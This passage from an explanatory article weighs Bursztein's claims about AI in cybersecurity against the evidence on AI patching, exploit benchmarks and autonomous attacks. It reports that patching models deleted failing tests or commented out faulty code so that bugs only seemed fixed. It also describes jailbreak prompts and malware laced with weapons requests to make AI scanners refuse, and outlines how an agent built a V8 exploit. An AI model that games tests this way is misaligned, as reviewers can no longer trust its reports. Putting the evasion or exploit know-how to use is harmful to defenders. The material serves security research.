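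For patching, he cited a 15% success rate on simple bugs. The figure comes from *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024), which describes a system for fixing bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a program as it runs and report errors such as reading memory before it has been written to. The system reproduced each bug, used a small model to guess which file needed changing, asked a language model for a fix, and tested the result. Early models fixed about 5% of the bugs, and a version of Gemini trained on several thousand earlier fixes reached 15%.

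Some fixes only made the error disappear. The model commented out the code that caused a problem, or deleted the test that detected it. In another case, two parts of a program interfered with each other when they ran at the same time, and the model made them run one after the other. A patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and passing the existing tests does not prove that it does either. After the automatic checks, human reviewers still rejected 10–20% of the proposed fixes.

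The engineers responsible for the code then accepted about 95% of the remaining fixes without discussion, a higher rate than for changes written by people. Nowakowski and Keller suspected that some reviewers trusted the fixes too readily because a machine had produced them. By January 2024 Google had accepted several hundred fixes, each of which would have taken an engineer about two hours. Bursztein nevertheless told his audience that patching was nowhere near accurate enough for production. Google could still use the fixes because its system included two rounds of human review.

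Google's later tools put much more effort into checking. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) presented an agent that had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Bursztein is not among the people they credit. CodeMender uses a debugger and other analysis tools to find a flaw's underlying cause, and a second language model compares the old and new code for unwanted changes. In one case the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

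In July 2026 Google opened a preview of CodeMender to customers. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) explain in *Now in preview* that the agent first builds a working exploit in an isolated environment to confirm that a flaw is real, then writes and tests a patch. A developer still has to approve the patch.

On the same day, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a small model trained to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. It is cheap enough for CodeMender to run several times on the same code. In a fixed number of runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, it found 55 confirmed flaws, compared with 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These figures count flaws found, so they can't be compared with the 15% patching rate from 2024. The model also wrote a fully reliable exploit for a flaw in one of Google's own services.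 Google limited access to governments and trusted partners to reduce the risk of misuse.

An outside test found that patching by language models was still unreliable in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. This was a subtler version of what Google's engineers saw in 2024. The test is weak evidence about routine bugs because it covered only six difficult cases, and it did not include CodeMender.

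### Incident summaries

When a company discovers an intrusion, its security team has to keep managers, lawyers and other engineers informed while trying to stop the attacker. In a Google experiment that Bursztein presented in 2024, staff who started from a language model's draft wrote incident summaries 51% faster than those who started from scratch. Readers judged the model's summaries about as good as those written by people, and the model followed the writing guidelines more consistently.

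The gain was limited to writing. The model needed carefully structured data and could not work out how the intrusion had happened, and an analyst had to check every summary. Bursztein's talk *AI for Cybersecurity*, given later in 2024 for people wondering where to begin with AI, concentrated on content review and summaries, the two uses that did not require training a new model.

Bursztein then co-authored a study with Kramer, Rosique and others on integrating language models into incident response. It appeared in 2025 at SOUPS, a conference on how people use security and privacy tools. The same year, he and seven colleagues gave a Black Hat talk on a harder part of incident response, having AI analyse an incident's timeline and search for intruders on its own.

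### Sec-Gemini

Sec-Gemini brings several of these tasks together in one assistant. *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) introduced it in April 2025 as a version of Gemini connected to security tools and frequently updated data. Its sources include Google Threat Intelligence, research on attackers from Google's security company Mandiant, and OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. If an analyst asks about Salt Typhoon, for example, Sec-Gemini identifies it as a group of attackers, describes it, and explains the vulnerabilities connected with it. Google offered the model free to selected organisations and professionals for research.

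Bursztein and Tishchenko reported that Sec-Gemini beat other models by at least 11% on CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about cyber threats. It led by at least 10.5% on CTI-Root Cause Mapping, in which a model reads a vulnerability's description and classifies the underlying mistake using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They attributed the leads to its data sources. The results therefore show that it helps to give a model current, specialised information, which the competing models may not have had. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can investigate a live intrusion.

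Sec-Gemini had a more practical trial at the DEF CON 33 hacker conference in August 2025, where Google and Airbus ran a contest for people working with AI on security puzzles. Nearly 500 participants completed the introductory challenges, and 23% of them had never used AI for cybersecurity. Sec-Gemini was available as an optional assistant, alongside other companies' models. Bursztein and Tishchenko (2025) report in *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* that 77% of survey respondents found Sec-Gemini very or extremely helpful. They do not report how many people answered the survey, how the other assistants scored, or whether Sec-Gemini's users solved more puzzles.

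Google still called Sec-Gemini experimental that September and was using feedback from the contest to improve the next version. In January 2026 Bursztein discussed on the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2026) why DeepMind had built it. Google's main cybersecurity models of 2026 have had other names. Gemini 4 Carbon followed 3.5 Flash Cyber in October and scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of work on software vulnerabilities. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Google is offering it first to vetted defenders.

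## Whether AI favours defenders: his claim and the evidence

Bursztein ended his 2024 RSA talk by predicting that AI would give the advantage in cybersecurity back to defenders. According to SC Media, he said this would happen "eventually" because the benefits of using AI were so large, but not "in a matter of months", as people imagined. In the meantime, he saw AI making attacks easier to carry out while greatly increasing the amount of work defenders could do.

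Bursztein set no date for his claim, so nothing that happened by 2026 could prove him wrong, but his reasons can be tested against events. One starts from the advantage attackers already have. When he and Tishchenko announced Sec-Gemini in 2025, they said that defenders have to guard against every threat, while an attacker needs only one vulnerability. If a bank patches 4,999 of its 5,000 servers, an intruder can still get in through the last one. AI could help the bank more than the intruder because the bank has much more to check.

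His other reason is that defenders have more data. He told Asia Economy in a 2024 interview in Seoul (*AI Lowering Attack and Defense Hurdles... Trust Boundaries Are Breaking Down*) that AI detects attacks more accurately as the amount of data grows, which frees people for harder problems. A company can record everything that happens on its network, whereas an intruder has to work out how the network fits together.

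The argument from data is strongest for detection, which includes much of Bursztein's own work, such as Gmail's filters and Facade. It is weaker for software flaws, because anyone can download an open-source program and search it with the same model its developers use. The developers have to find a flaw before attackers do and also fix it.

### What attackers could do in 2024

Bursztein described deepfakes and phishing as the present dangers. State-backed groups had used deepfakes in 2022, and by 2024 ordinary criminals could cheaply produce fake audio, video and images for scams. In Seoul he gave the example of a caller who demands money in a relative's cloned voice. He said the technology was not entirely new but had once required programming skill. Language models could also use public information about a person to write a convincing email that appeared to come from a colleague.

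He was less worried about malware. He said a language model might help an attacker create malicious documents that traditional antivirus software would miss, but there was "no real world evidence yet". He listed 14 underground services, including FraudGPT and DarkBARD, which charged up to $199 a month. Several were either models without safety rules or ordinary models with jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its rules. He showed a sample of AI-generated attack code that clearly did not work, and cited other research that had found models unable to write exploits. State-backed hackers mostly used AI for routine work such as translation, background research and improving scripts.

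The following year, DeepMind proposed a way to track how this was changing. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They thank Bursztein for guidance, but he is not an author. They chose seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
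- interception of messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks, which use a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about

They then divided each type into the stages of the attack chain, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, and looked for the stages that take the most resources. For example, finding a zero-day vulnerability can take an expert months, so most criminals can't carry out such attacks. They propose measuring how much AI reduces the resources each stage needs, much as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods. A large reduction at a demanding stage could bring in many new attackers, while a reduction at an easy stage would change little.

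In an initial evaluation, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, allowing up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on tasks such as avoiding detection but only 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. The researchers concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, but did not yet give them breakthrough abilities.

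### ExploitGym

By May 2026 that conclusion was out of date. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, which Bursztein had found they could not do two years earlier. He is a co-author, but the academic authors designed the benchmark and the experiments. The authors from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave feedback, arranged access to their companies' models and helped run some of the tests.

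Each task starts with a real flaw and an input that triggers it, such as a malformed file that crashes a program. A crash alone is of limited use to an attacker, so the agent has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The agent receives the program's source code and a description of the flaw, but not the patch. Of the 898 vulnerabilities, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

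The researchers check each success in two stages. First, the agent has to submit a secret code that it can read only by running unauthorised code on the target. A second AI agent then examines the record of the attempt to decide whether the exploit used the assigned flaw or an easier one. Human experts also judged a sample of 58 attempts. One AI judge's verdicts matched theirs in all 58, and another's matched in 56.

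The researchers ran the main test with the standard defences built into modern software switched off. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Got the secret through any flaw | Used the assigned flaw | Also succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
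| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

One GPT-5.4 attempt shows how much work an exploit takes. The agent began with five lines of JavaScript that crashed a test version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the released version. It then found a variation that made the released version treat another kind of object as text and read past the object's end. From the leaked data, the agent learned where things were stored in memory, and it used this to forge an object that let it read any address. Finally, it redirected part of V8 to run the program that revealed the secret.

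GPT-5.4 could not repeat this with the defences on. One of them, address space layout randomisation, places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses each time it starts. Together the defences stopped more than 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the successful agents got past the randomisation by overwriting only part of an address and guessing the rest.

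The 226 tasks in which Mythos Preview got the secret matter more to a real attacker than the 157 in which it used the assigned flaw, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. When agents switched flaws, they had usually found a more useful one near the one assigned. This is the attackers' advantage that Bursztein and Tishchenko described, although the models' training data may have included some flaws in these older versions of the software.

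The researchers obtained these figures without the safeguards that companies normally apply. When they restored OpenAI's usual safety filters, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5. Such filters cannot stop someone who runs a capable model on their own computers.

Bursztein's 2024 remark about exploits was consistent with the research of the time, but it was out of date within two years. Scores have kept rising since. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model of that name scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in May. A longer time limit could explain part of this gap, since Mythos Preview, when given six hours, was still solving new tasks after the first two. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

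Irregular, which supplied DeepMind's 50 challenges when it was called Pattern Labs, found a similar rise. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once in one of the company's current test suites. On real software and hardware with no planted flaws, the model succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

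### From single exploits to whole networks

An exploit is only one stage of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on simulated company networks. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of one such attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

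The institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

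### Attacks run by AI in 2026

Criminals were also giving more of the work to AI agents. In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described an attacker who compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a team of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents searched for credentials, fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. Google had also reported in May the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit, but it had not yet seen a fully autonomous series of attacks in use.

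Some attackers also targeted defenders' AI. They added extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons to their malware, probably so that a language model checking the file would refuse to continue and miss the malicious code. In Bursztein's 2018 terms, this is an adversarial input, one that exploits a safety rule ordinary malware classifiers do not have.

Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had crossed "a significant threshold". Investigators had found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which connects several AI agents and language models. It compares the code of popular web software before and after each patch, identifies the flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. It targets sites that have not yet installed the patch.

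Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. The server held data stolen from victims, and its contents suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. But Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The discovery therefore shows that someone built and used such a system, but not how often it works.

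Less skilled attackers can also use free tools. The FBI warned in November that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source program for testing security, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. Google's analysts say that such tools "trade stealth for velocity" (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The traces they leave make them easier to catch, which favours defenders who monitor their networks. The analysts expect later versions to be stealthier.

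Many AI-written exploits also fail. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. Attackers nevertheless exploited 22 zero-day vulnerabilities in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. That count does not show how many of the attacks involved AI. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

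These attacks support one part of Bursztein's claim, that AI makes attacks easier to carry out. They also show that his 2024 view of malware no longer holds, since attackers now use AI to write and launch exploits as well as phishing emails.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Security expert Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins of Google and Gadi Evron made the opposing case in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025. They agree with Bursztein that attackers have long had the advantage, but warn that AI could "tip the scales completely" in attackers' favour.

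Their main concern is how much time defenders have to patch a flaw. Defenders have assumed that they have enough time after the flaw becomes known, and that withholding the details will hold attackers back. An agent that can quickly produce an exploit from public information undermines both assumptions. Greater speed or scale would be enough to help an average criminal, even if the agent were no more skilled than the best human hackers. The discovery of exploit_agent a year later bears out their concern about patching.

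Some of their other evidence could support either side. They cite XBOW, an AI company that reached the top of a US leaderboard for reporting vulnerabilities, and a government contest in which seven teams' systems found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. In both cases, the goal was to get the flaws fixed.

The best reply to Schneier and his co-authors is that defenders can use the same abilities first. Bursztein suggested at RSA in 2024 that if AI could accurately detect and patch a flaw when a programmer submits new code, it could remove the flaw before attackers could use it. Developers can check their code before release, and one correct patch can protect every user who installs it. Exploit-writing agents could also help by showing which reported flaws are dangerous enough to fix first. Schneier and his co-authors describe a similar future, which they call "continuous discovery/continuous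 repair", but they present it as speculation.

This reply works only if patching keeps pace with discovery, and the workload is growing. Google's analysts found that vulnerability disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Markovic. Hultquist said that attackers mostly go after known flaws, which suggests that many organisations are slow to fix them.

AI can write some of the patches, but Bursztein said in 2024 that checking them takes extensive tests, manual review or both. CodeMender's patches still need a developer's approval. Someone then has to install the patch. Google can update Gmail's servers itself, but a small organisation with an old web application depends on someone noticing the update. Until the patch is installed, attackers can study it to learn how to break in.

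Schneier and his co-authors suggest that organisations might one day use AI to patch other companies' software without waiting for the vendor. That could fix flaws sooner, but an unapproved patch might be wrong or incompatible with later updates, and it is unclear who would be liable for any damage.
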